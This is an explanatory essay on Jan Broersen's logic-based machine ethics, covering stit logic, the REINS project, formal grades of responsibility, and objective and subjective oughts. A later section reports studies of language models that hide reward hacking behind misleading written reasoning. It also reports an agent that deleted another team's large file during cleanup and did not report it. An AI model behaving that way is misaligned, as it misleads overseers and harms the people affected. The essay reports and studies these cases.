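# Jan Broersen on logic-based machine ethics and verifiable ethical systems

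## Machine ethics, the logic of obligation and the REINS project

Jan Broersen is professor of logical methods in artificial intelligence at Utrecht University. He received his doctorate in computer science from the VU University Amsterdam in 2003, according to *Project members*, the staff page of REINS, a research project he led. He gave his inaugural lecture on 11 May 2020, according to Utrecht University. He argues that responsible AI needs explicit representations of action, knowledge, intention and obligation, in symbols that a person can read and a computer can reason with.

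This places him in machine ethics, the attempt to give artificial systems the capacity to make moral or legal decisions. Much of the ethics of AI instead deals with what people may do with AI, such as whose data they may collect or whom they may watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes AI systems as objects, the tools that humans make and use, from AI systems as subjects, which are the concern of machine ethics and might need an ethics of their own.

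Machine ethics can use symbolic methods, data-driven methods, or a mixture. With symbolic methods, a programmer writes a rule, such as "give way to pedestrians on the pavement", in a formal notation, and the machine derives its conclusions from the rule step by step. With data-driven methods, engineers fit a system's behaviour to examples or to people's feedback, without anyone having to write the rule. Broersen works on symbolic methods because he thinks responsibility is too abstract for a machine to learn from data alone.

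### Two logics and two ways to compute with them

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds an operator O, meaning "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic, so "the bleeding ought to stop" becomes O stopped. One operator is enough because something is prohibited if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if it is not prohibited.

O stopped does not specify who ought to stop the bleeding. Expressing that requires a logic of agency, and Broersen uses stit logic, which philosophers built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". "The doctor stops the bleeding" becomes [doctor] stopped, and "the doctor ought to stop the bleeding" becomes O [doctor] stopped. Stit logic represents time as a branching tree. At each moment an agent has one or more choices, and each choice keeps some of the possible futures and rules out the rest. The formula [doctor]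 stopped is true when the bleeding stops in every future that the doctor's choice keeps. A doctor who gives a drug that works half the time has therefore not seen to it that the bleeding stopped, even if the drug happens to work.

The example of the doctors comes from *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), by Broersen and Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca, a logician on his project. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca want to excuse a doctor who ought to stop the bleeding but does not know how, so they add an operator, K, for knowledge in a minimal sense. An agent knows something when it is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A machine can "know" things in this sense because its sensor readings rule out some situations.

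Once a sentence is written as a formula, a computer can process it. In model checking, an algorithm tests whether a given model of a system satisfies a formula. For example, engineers might describe a lift controller as a set of states with transitions between them, and have the algorithm search for a path on which the doors open between floors. In theorem proving, a program derives a formula from axioms by rules that a computer can check, and the result holds for every system of which the axioms are true.

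### What the project set out to build

"Responsible Intelligent Systems", or REINS, ran from 2014 to 2019 on a European Research Council grant. In its launch post, REINS listed surgical and military robots, self-driving cars, trading algorithms and pacemakers as devices to which people hand over more and more responsibility. It said that only the human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what such a device does, and that by delegating they risk losing track of their "indirect legal and moral liabilities".

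The REINS concern differs a little from the better-known "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. As 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, explains the gap, responsibility requires knowledge and control, but people know too little about a machine that keeps learning and have too little control over it, so perhaps no human is responsible for what it does. On the REINS view, some human is always responsible, but it is hard to find out who, and for what.

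REINS therefore planned to build an automatic checker. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the checker was to take as input models of an intelligent system, its environment, and a normative system such as a body of law. It was to answer decision problems (yes-or-no questions) about responsibility, liability and risk. For a delivery robot, the inputs would describe what the robot can do and detect, how people move on the street, and the local traffic and liability law. A lawyer or engineer could then ask whether, under that law, the operator is liable for a given collision.

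The project split the work into three research questions:

1. Which formal languages can represent what agents are responsible for, alone and together?
2. How can one reason formally about grades of responsibility and risk, relative to a normative system?
3. How can a computer carry out such checks for complex systems that interact with people?

For the first two, Broersen's team would design new logical languages, including one for collective responsibility and one for grades based on probability. For the third, they would translate those languages into related logics that already had fast model checkers and theorem provers. REINS described this as adapting techniques from system verification, which checks hardware and software for faults.

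### Cause, knowledge and intention

The word "responsible" is too coarse for such a checker. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her ankle. Broersen distinguishes three categories of responsibility. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, phrase them as three questions: who was the material author of the outcome, did the author act consciously, and did the author act intentionally? Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, gives a formula for each category. In the table, I stands for intention, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ◇ for "it was possible at that moment that".

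| Category | Formula for the robot | What a checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [robot] hurt ∧ ◇ [robot] ¬hurt | The robot's options, and what each one guaranteed |
| Informational | K [robot] hurt ∧ ◇ K [robot] ¬hurt | Also which situations the robot could tell apart |
| Motivational | K [robot] hurt ∧ I [robot] hurt ∧ ◇ K [robot] ¬hurt | Also what the robot was aiming at |

The last part of each formula reflects Ramírez Abarca's view that an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome. Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. This did not hold in the 2022 version, where the motivational formula contained no K and an agent could intentionally bring something about without being aware of it.

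In a variation of the accident, the robot could either drive on or stop, and a loose parcel was covering its camera. The robot is causally responsible because driving on injured the woman and stopping would have spared her. But it did not knowingly injure her, since its readings would have been the same on an empty pavement, where driving on need not hurt anyone. If the parcel had not been there and the readings had left no doubt that the woman was in its path, the responsibility would be informational. It would be motivational only if the collision were part of what the robot was trying to achieve, for example if its planning software had chosen to clear the pavement by knocking people over.

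Each category also has a passive form, for omissions, which changes the verdict in the covered-camera case. An agent is passively responsible in the informational sense if the harm occurs, the agent knew that it was not ruling the harm out, and it could knowingly have ruled it out. If pedestrians may step out at any moment, stopping guarantees that nobody gets hurt, and driving blind does not. So the robot knowingly failed to prevent an injury, although it did not knowingly injure the woman. This seems the right description, and asking only whether the robot knew would miss it.

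Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, use a bomb-squad example to show why an agent's knowledge matters when judging what the agent did. Luther has to cut a wire without knowing which detonators his colleague has secured. He cuts the red one, which has the better odds, and the bomb goes off. In a second version, he has found out which detonators are secured, secretly works for the terrorists, and cuts the same red wire with the same result. A checker that looked only at actions and outcomes would treat the two cases alike.

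The timing of the agent's knowledge also matters. The same paper distinguishes four kinds of knowledge: what an agent knows regardless of what it chooses, what it knows once it has chosen but before it learns what others are doing, what it knows after everyone has acted, and knowing how to bring about an outcome. An investigator reading the robot's log after the collision would have to keep these apart, or the robot would seem to have known about the pedestrian all along.

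### Modes of the guilty mind

Ramírez Abarca traces the three categories to Broersen (2010), a paper on criminal law titled *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea*, which the *Journal of Applied Logic* published in 2011. Criminal law generally requires a guilty act (actus reus) and a guilty mind (mens rea). Broersen takes five grades of mens rea from American law. The most culpable offender acts purposefully, and the next acts knowingly, certain of the result. The third acts recklessly, which Broersen reads as knowingly running the risk. The fourth is negligent, unaware of what a reasonable person would have noticed. The fifth grade is strict liability, under which the offender's state of mind is irrelevant.

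Broersen orders these by the excuses they allow. "I had no bad intentions" is a defence if the offence requires purpose, but not if it requires only knowledge. No excuse of this kind works under strict liability. His example is a pedestrian who walks through a red light and tells the police officer that they did not do it knowingly.

To put this into logic, he defines an agent as having an obligation if failing to meet it brings about a violation. He then varies what counts as failing. For example, the robot's obligation might be to see to it that everyone stays safe.

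- Under strict liability there is a violation whenever the robot does not see to it that everyone is safe: ¬[robot] safe.
- Under recklessness there is one whenever it does not *knowingly* see to it: ¬K [robot] safe.
- Under the "knowingly" grade there is one only if it knowingly brings about the opposite: K [robot] ¬safe.

While writing these out, Broersen noticed a further possibility, K ¬[robot] safe, where the agent knows that it is not ensuring safety. The robot with the covered camera is an example. Broersen places this possibility between "knowingly" and "recklessly", and takes it as a sign that the law's classification could be finer.

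The definitions do not always match the law. A robot that guaranteed everyone's safety without knowing it would break the recklessness rule but satisfy the strict-liability rule. That makes recklessness the stricter standard, although both Broersen and the law treat strict liability as the strictest. Broersen also gives negligence no formula of its own. He groups it with strict liability because the agent's actual knowledge makes no difference in either case. He leaves what a reasonable person would have foreseen for discussion outside the logic, though this may well be the most important question in accidents involving robots.

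Broersen left purposeful acts for later research, and intention became the subject of a companion paper, *Making a Start with the stit Logic Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011). He made one choice in the mens rea paper with computers in mind, which was to let actions take effect at the next moment. This makes his basic logic of action decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid. No such algorithm exists for the usual stit logics for several agents, in which actions take effect at once.

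### What REINS delivered

All of this concerns a checker outside the robot. REINS's second task was to give a system its own moral and legal reasoning, and CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* reserves the name "machine ethics" for this task. The two tasks are separable. One can check who is responsible for an accident with a lift, even though a lift does no moral reasoning. And a robot with excellent moral rules may still injure someone, in which case somebody has to work out who is liable.

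In the summary, the checker focuses on a system's "intention forming mechanisms", which one would use to trace a bad outcome back to the people who designed them. The robot's intention in the table's last row therefore serves mainly as a way to find those people. This focus also means, as the summary acknowledges, that the approach presupposes symbolic programming. If a robot's goals aren't written in a form the checker can read, someone has to reconstruct them first, and the motivational verdict can be no more reliable than that reconstruction.

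On this side, the project delivered several stit formalisms that can represent responsibility but left the programming to future work. The launch post had promised formal blueprints for a prototype rather than a finished product, which makes this less of a failure, but the third research question stayed largely unanswered. For the second task, the summary proposes a rule-based deontic logic with priorities that a system would learn from moral feedback.

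The later theory also has gaps. Ramírez Abarca proved in 2023 that his axioms are sound, meaning that they yield only valid formulas. He left open whether they yield all valid formulas, which he could prove only for a variant with one fewer axiom. He also left open whether the logic is decidable, how much computation it takes and how to implement it.

Others have got further with grades of responsibility, by a different route. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If it brakes, the first car still fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. Mu and Najib ask how likely the crash would have been if one car, or both, had done its best to avoid it. With both cars behaving as they did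 the probability is 1. If only the second car had tried to stop it would have been 0.6, if only the first had tried 0.2, and if both had tried 0.12. A car's degree of responsibility is the amount that its failure to brake adds to the probability, averaged over the two cases in which the other car does and does not try:

- first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

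The remaining 0.12 is the risk neither car could have removed. The first car bears more because it had the better chance of stopping. Mu and Najib also prove that model checking for their logic needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which is the kind of result REINS sought with its third question. But the degrees of responsibility do not depend on what either car could detect or was aiming at. In Broersen's terms they measure causal responsibility, so Luther would get the same score whether he guessed wrong or intended the outcome.

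## Broersen's case against learning morality from data

In December 2018, as REINS was drawing to a close, Broersen invited researchers to its final symposium. His invitation, *Call for Participation Symposium on Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht 11-13 February 2019* (Broersen, 2018), described responsibility as "too abstract and precarious a notion to be learned through data-driven approaches". Six days earlier, REINS (2018) had announced the same event with a milder claim, that its own approach had "a higher chance of success than any data-driven approach". (That announcement put the symposium in February 2018, which must be a slip, since the recordings in REINS's *Library* date from February 2019.) The stronger wording implies that learning cannot work, while the milder one implies only that logic is more likely to succeed. Both announcements list the interplay of the two approaches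 as a direction for future work.

Neither announcement explains why abstractness should be an obstacle, but the bomb-squad example suggests a reason. A system that learned only from actions and outcomes could not tell whether Luther made an unlucky guess or committed sabotage. This is a good argument against learning responsibility from behaviour, but a weaker one against learning it from language, because language models learn from texts such as court judgments and novels, which describe at length what people knew and intended.

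Broersen made more specific arguments in short posts for the REINS blog in 2017 and 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Some have held up better than others.

### Bias in the data and bias in the reasoning

In the REINS post *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, Broersen responds to an article proposing that people train AI to identify good and evil and then let it teach them morality. The article's argument was that people should consult a well-trained machine because, unlike them, it has no biases. Broersen replies that all experience shows such systems copy the biases of whoever supplies the training examples, and that they probably magnify them.

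Broersen gives a simple example in Utrecht University's *Unboxing the black box of AI*, an article from 2020 or later. A developer who prefers dogs trains a pet recogniser on a million pictures of dogs and a few thousand of cats, and the program is worse at recognising cats. Similarly, a hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past choices will probably prefer men if the company did. But he adds that a known bias is easier to remove from a machine than from most humans.

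By 2025 he was more optimistic still. DUB, Utrecht University's news site, interviewed him a few days after he gave a lecture on AI and the climate, which Utrecht University Library's *One Book One Campus* (2025) lists for 9 October 2025 as a talk on "AI as climate ally". In the interview, *I never thought I'd ever portray AI as a climate ally*, he argues that chatbots could make accurate information about climate change more accessible. He says large language models learn from so much text that biases are "somehow outpaced", and extreme opinions and conspiracy theories even out.

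For large language models, at least on factual questions, this reverses his earlier view that learning systems magnify bias. It is doubtful that the reversal is justified. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a prejudice that most writers share, however much they write. Henry Prakken, a computer scientist at Utrecht who works on legal argument, gives an example in his inaugural lecture, *Kunnen computers juridisch argumenteren?* ("Can computers argue about law?", Prakken 2024). In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4 was more likely to judge that people had committed crimes if they used an African American dialect. Climate science is a favourable case for Broersen because a model can learn from a large expert literature, whereas on many moral questions there is no such consensus.

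His own example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, also both supports and weakens his argument. Grok agreed with the scientific consensus when it appeared in 2023, but has since reportedly become more inclined than its competitors to deny climate change. Broersen says that a company that wants to steer a model has to work against everything the model has already learned. DUB's unsigned reply, *AI as a climate ally?*, points out that Grok's company seems to have succeeded. The objection is fair, because the difficulty of steering a model is little reassurance if its owner manages it anyway.

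Broersen also argues that a system can learn bias from accurate data. REINS's *Wat are the origins of bias in AI systems?* presents this argument in response to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had said in a video that people, not machines, are racist or sexist. Broersen disagrees. A system that learns from accurate data about academics, which show that few logicians are women, can easily conclude that women are not good at logic. That conclusion is false because something other than ability explains the numbers. According to Broersen, the system makes this mistake because learning systems cannot distinguish causes from mere statistical relations.

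One could also blame whoever chose what the system should predict. A headcount contains no information about ability, and a model that predicts a given logician is probably a man will usually be right. The problem is using that prediction to screen job applicants. Either way, a person or a system has to represent why the correlation holds, which a model of correlations alone does not do.

Prakken describes the same mistake in a courtroom. Suppose a judge considers whether a prison sentence would cost the defendant his job. Employment correlates with neighbourhood, so an algorithm that learns from past sentences will find a link between neighbourhood and prison. But no judge could tell one defendant that he is going to prison because he lives in the Schilderswijk, a poor part of The Hague, and that his accomplice gets a suspended sentence because he lives in wealthy Wassenaar. Real systems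 have had this flaw. One program predicted with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Other researchers found that the three phrases that best predicted a violation included "district prosecution office" and "the first applicant", which are legally irrelevant.

This argument depended more on the technology of its time than Broersen's others did. He wrote that learning systems were bad at causal, social, moral and common-sense reasoning, which is no longer true of such systems in general. Current language models can explain why a shortage of female logicians is no evidence about women's talent. The objection still fully applies to simpler statistical predictors of the kind Prakken discusses. Broersen's remedy was to give learning systems explicit symbolic knowledge, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to make that work.

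### Moral examples and written principles

Broersen thought the biggest mistake in the article about good and evil was its assumption that morality is whatever a huge set of moral examples has in common. He did not elaborate, but at least two arguments could support him. First, examples record what people approved of, so examples from a slave-owning society would teach a machine that slavery is permissible. Second, more than one rule fits any set of examples. If every broken promise in the set also hurts somebody, a machine cannot tell whether the act is wrong because it breaks a promise or because it hurts somebody.

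AI companies now use written principles as well as examples. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written "constitution", and OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements are used as feedback in further training. OpenAI has also trained models to reason about the relevant passages of its written policies before answering.

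This answers much of the objection. A company can settle a question that the examples leave open by writing down, for instance, that breaking a promise is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. It can also write down a principle that most of the examples violate. Outsiders can read the principles and argue about them, which they could not do with a million labelled examples.

The objection still applies to how the principle takes effect. The symbolic systems that Broersen favours execute the rule itself, whereas in a language model the rule influences training, and people have to test the model to find out what it learned. A company may write an excellent principle about promises and still not know whether its model will apply it to an untested case.

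Broersen's alternative also has a drawback, which Prakken illustrates with an example. A law says that a late application for benefits is inadmissible unless the applicant has a reasonable excuse. The designers of a rule-based system had to make "reasonable excuse" computable, so they decided that anyone up to seven days late had one and anyone later did not. The system would therefore reject someone who applied eight days late after a week in hospital, although a court might well have accepted the excuse. A language model can apply "reasonable excuse" to the circumstances of a case without anyone defining the phrase in advance, though it may judge badly.

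Prakken regards this as part of a wider difficulty. Researchers have found it hard to write down, on a large scale, how people weigh interests or sense that something is unjust. This "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" has largely confined knowledge-based systems to small, specialised fields. Broersen claims that responsibility is too abstract to learn from data, but one could reply that it may also be too abstract to program.

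### Stated reasons and operative reasons

In October 2017 the *Guardian* reported that a new version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had become the best player in the world after three days of playing against itself. It had supposedly derived thousands of years of human knowledge of the game. In REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, Broersen objects that all of this knowledge is implicit. AlphaGo cannot communicate it, and people can get it out of the machine only by playing against it. Human knowledge of Go is largely explicit, he says, because people can discuss it and write it down.

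He probably overstates the role of reasons in human play, since strong players often choose a move because it looks right and explain it afterwards. But the contrast matters for morality because someone who harms another person is expected to give reasons that others can examine, and AlphaGo produced no reasons for its moves.

The reasons that language models give, often at length and before they answer, may not be the ones that determine the answer. In a 2023 experiment that Prakken found very disturbing, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a series of multiple-choice questions to which the correct answer was always A. The model became more likely to choose A. On a further question whose correct answer was B, it could still choose A and support it with an argument about the subject matter, without mentioning the pattern that had led it to choose A.

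GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the problem has not gone away. Developers now train models to solve tasks by rewarding success, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

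| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the features in the first row, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run with the penalty was small and wasn't used for any released model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google's result gives developers a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but it doesn't show that written reasoning is worthless.

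Avoiding that mistake may not be enough, though. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained openly available models on programming tasks. In some runs they added a standard penalty, not aimed at shortcuts, that keeps a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Those models learned to take shortcuts while writing as though they were really solving the problem.

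Broersen's complaint that the machine cannot put its knowledge into words no longer holds for the leading systems, but people still cannot get at the knowledge that produces the behaviour, at least if they rely on the model's own account. In one respect these systems are worse than AlphaGo, because their explanations can mislead people and AlphaGo gave none. A rule-based reasoner's explanation is more reliable because the derivation it prints is the calculation that produced the answer.

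### Goals and search spaces

Broersen did not think that the lack of a learned morality made AI systems dangerous in themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in a paper on "basic AI drives" that systems that pursue goals tend to treat any means as acceptable. In principle, even a chess program might try to acquire more computing power or harm people who stood in its way in order to win.

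In 2018 Broersen called this a major mistake. He had searched online for anyone else making his objection and found nobody, so he sketched it himself in REINS's *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. He first denies that present systems have goals as people do. The designers have the goals, and the program only follows an algorithm through a "search space" they defined, such as the possible moves in chess. He is willing to accept talk of goals as a useful shorthand, though. His main point, which does not depend on that denial, is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves. Threatening a grandmaster is not a move in that space, so no amount of computing power could lead the program to it.

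Broersen thinks that extending the space to include actions outside chess begs the question, because then of course the system can find harmful tactics. He writes that if people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This concession now covers many of the most important AI systems. A general-purpose AI agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages on real computers, so many of its possible actions affect other people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on the AI safety firm Gray Swan's tests of agents in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments. In one case, somebody asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

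Broersen's argument about search spaces is still correct. People gave that agent its access, and it did nothing outside the space they had defined. But the space was so wide that this limit offers little protection. Broersen doubted that anyone could describe a fully general search space, since it would have to be infinite along too many dimensions. The builders of agents avoided having to describe one by connecting a language model to a computer and letting it write its own commands.

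The deleted file only partly supports Omohundro. The agent used harmful means to reach an assigned goal, the pattern he predicted, but it did not try to gain power. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models faced the same test, so the search space cannot explain the difference, and much of it presumably comes from training. This suggests that a system can learn a good deal of restraint from data, which counts against the stronger form of Broersen's claim about learning. Someone with Broersen's interest in verification would still want a guarantee, which a low rate in 25 scenarios does not provide.

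### Prakken's answer to ChatGPT

Broersen continued to defend the use of logic after REINS ended. *Responsible Machines?* (Studium Generale Maastricht University, 2022) announced a lecture in which he would argue that formalisation and logic are indispensable for programming machines responsibly. He gave it on 19 September, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2025 DUB interview concerns factual information and does not change that position.

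In September 2024, Prakken, who has spent his career on knowledge-based AI, addressed the question more directly by asking whether ChatGPT had made his kind of research obsolete. He concluded that it had not, mainly because language models were too unreliable for serious legal judgement. His evidence included a study in which GPT-4 made up legal information in 43% of its answers. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, and Prakken allowed that purely generative systems might one day be reliable enough. His other reason, which depends less on the model, was that experts can inspect what knowledge goes into a rule-based system and how the system applies it. Evaluating a language model often means only testing its output, and he thought nobody yet knew how to do this properly for legal argument.

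He therefore proposes a hybrid system in which a knowledge-based core does the legal reasoning, and a language model translates the user's words into formal language and the system's conclusions back into ordinary language. The Dutch police already use something similar for reports of online fraud. A citizen types in what happened, and language technology extracts the facts. A rule-based program then weighs evidence of fraud, such as goods that never arrived, against evidence that the shop is legitimate, such as a recognised quality mark.

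This is more modest than Broersen's 2018 claim and easier to defend, because Prakken only needs to show that people can check legal reasoning more easily when it is explicit, not that it is too abstract to learn. But the hybrid still relies on a trained language model to turn the citizen's ordinary words into formal facts. If the model gets those facts wrong, the system will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts, and the derivation will look just as sound.

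## Proving what an agent ought to do given what it knows

Broersen's most developed alternative to learned morality is a logic for proving what an agent ought to do, even when the agent lacks some of the facts. He and Ramírez Abarca present it in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, which is also the source of the example of the doctor who does not know how to stop the bleeding. They build on the work of John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, who derives obligations by comparing the outcomes of the available actions.

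### How values become obligations

A history is a complete path through stit logic's branching tree of time, and an action is the set of histories that it leaves possible. Horty assigns each history a numerical value, which might represent total happiness or how well the history complies with a hospital's rules. This value applies to everyone involved and need not match what the agent wants.

The next step is to compare actions. Action A is at least as good as action B if even the worst history in A is no worse than the best history in B:

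Value(b) ≤ Value(a), for every history a in A and every history b in B

Action A dominates action B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. If other agents act at the same moment, A and B are compared separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. For any sentence φ, the agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true in every history of every optimal action.

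### The hidden coin

Horty devised three puzzles in which this definition gives strange results. In each, somebody puts a coin on a table and hides it from the agent, who can bet heads, bet tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one nothing. Refraining pays €5 in the first puzzle, €10 in the second and nothing in the third.

In the first puzzle, if the coin lies heads up, betting heads is worth 10, refraining 5 and betting tails 0, so betting heads is the only optimal action. If the coin lies tails up, the only optimal action is betting tails. Either way the optimal action is a bet, so the agent ought to gamble. The agent can work this out without seeing the coin, so it also knows that it ought to gamble. Yet taking the safe €5 seems reasonable.

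Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by distinguishing two oughts. Horty's ought becomes the objective one, which depends on how things are. The subjective ought compares actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every such situation and the reverse is not true. The agent subjectively ought to bring about whatever every undominated action guarantees in all of these situations. In the table, the first number in each pair is the payoff if the coin is heads, and the second is the payoff if it is tails.

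| | Refraining pays €5 | Refraining pays €10 | Refraining pays €0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Bet tails | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Refrain | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Subjectively optimal | all three | refrain | both bets |
| Subjective duty | none | not to gamble | to gamble, but not to win |

In the first puzzle, each action does better than the others in one situation or worse in another, so none dominates and the agent no longer has a duty to gamble. In the second, refraining pays as much as a correct bet and more than a wrong one. The agent therefore subjectively ought to refrain, but it has no objective duty to, because the correct bet is just as good. In the third, the agent knows that it objectively ought to win, but this doesn't help it choose a bet. It has no subjective duty to win, since either bet may lose.

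The last column corrects an error in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's preprint, which lists all three actions as subjectively optimal in the third puzzle. By their definition, betting heads dominates refraining, because it pays more if the coin is heads and the same if it is tails. So the agent subjectively ought to gamble, which makes sense when a bet costs nothing. The correction does not change their verdict on winning, which is the point of the puzzle. The error may come from the version of the puzzle in Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018), where the agent cannot refrain and the list of optimal actions is correct.

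Horty's solution gives practically the same verdicts. It uses the action types that Horty and Pacuit (2017) added to stit logic in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. "Betting heads" is one such type, and its outcome depends on the coin. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that agents in Horty's models cannot know which action they are performing. In their version, the bettor knows its bet and is ignorant only of the coin. They also wanted a logic with a manageable set of axioms, which action types made difficult.

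### What the axioms can prove

The main technical result of *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* is a sound and complete set of axioms, which means that the formulas provable from them are exactly those true in every model. A user of a theorem prover needs soundness to trust the proofs it finds, and completeness to be sure that every such formula has a proof.

One axiom carries most of the moral weight. With Oₛ for the subjective ought, it reads:

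Oₛ [agent] φ → ◇ K φ

If an agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ, then it has an option that it knows would guarantee φ. This is a version of Kant's principle that ought implies can, and it excuses the doctor. The doctor has an objective duty to stop the bleeding, because some treatment would stop it, but no subjective duty, because there is no treatment that the doctor knows would work. The axiom is true because at least one action is always undominated, and by definition that action guarantees φ in every situation the agent cannot rule out.

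Under another axiom, agents always know their subjective duties. This makes negligence hard to account for. A robot that never checks its camera escapes duties it would have had if it had looked. Blaming it requires identifying an earlier moment when it knew it ought to check.

One odd consequence of the axioms is that anything an agent knows to be settled, meaning true whatever anyone now does, counts as one of its subjective duties. A nursing robot that knows its patient has died therefore subjectively ought to see to it that the patient is dead. This is mathematically harmless, but an engineer who uses a theorem prover to find the robot's duties will want to filter out such results. One way is to require that the agent could have prevented the outcome, as Ramírez Abarca's later formulas for responsibility do.

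A more serious limitation is that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove completeness only for models with two value functions, one for each ought. They are sceptical of this device themselves, because the difference between the two oughts is supposed to come from knowledge rather than values. With a single value function, an agent can never have a subjective duty to do the opposite of what it objectively ought to do. If one action is at least as good as another in every situation that the agent cannot rule out, it is at least as good in the actual one. With two value functions the duties can conflict, since stopping may be better according to the objective values and driving on better according to the subjective ones. The axioms are sound for those models too, so a theorem prover that used them could not prove that the duties never conflict, which is a basic truth about the single-function models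 that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen want. Adding this truth as an axiom would close the gap, though there may be others.

### Adding probabilities

Dominance yields a duty only if some action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the truth is. In practice this condition is often too strict. For the delivery robot with a parcel over its camera, driving on might be worth 1 if the pavement is empty and −100 if someone is in the way, while stopping is worth 0 in either case. Driving is better if the pavement is empty but worse if it isn't, so neither action dominates. The robot therefore has no subjective duty to stop, and a logic that allows it to drive blind is not much use for safety.

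In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) add the agent's beliefs, represented as probabilities, and define a third ought, the doxastic ought (from the Greek for belief). It requires whatever all the actions with the highest expected value guarantee. An action's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is in the way, driving on has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, and the robot ought to stop.

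The same calculation changes the first coin puzzle if the agent thinks heads has a 60% chance:

- bet heads: 0.6 × €10 = €6
- bet tails: 0.4 × €10 = €4
- refrain: €5

The agent now ought to bet heads. With a fair coin, all three options are worth €5, so the agent has no duty to gamble. But if the chance of heads is 51%, the agent again ought to bet, giving up a certain €5 for an average gain of ten cents. Anyone who thought keeping the safe €5 was reasonable before will probably think so here too. One can build risk aversion into the values, but then somebody has to decide how strong it should be.

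The paper's example comes from the film *The Verdict*. Because of a mistake in a patient's chart, an anaesthetist does not know that the patient has just eaten. She gives the anaesthetic, which is deadly on a full stomach, and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign a value of 1 to a successful anaesthetic, 0 to refusing to give it and −1 to the death. Objectively, she ought to have refused. Subjectively, she had no duty either way, because neither action dominates the other. Doxastically, she ought to have given the anaesthetic, because she thought the patient had probably not eaten, and this is a reason to excuse her.

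That seems the right verdict, but it depends heavily on the numbers. If p is the probability she assigns to an empty stomach, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so she has a duty to give it whenever p is above one half. But no anaesthetist should go ahead when only 51% sure. The threshold is too low because a death counts as no worse than a successful anaesthetic is good. If the death has a value of −100, she needs to be just over 99% sure. The logic works with either number and provides no way to choose between them.

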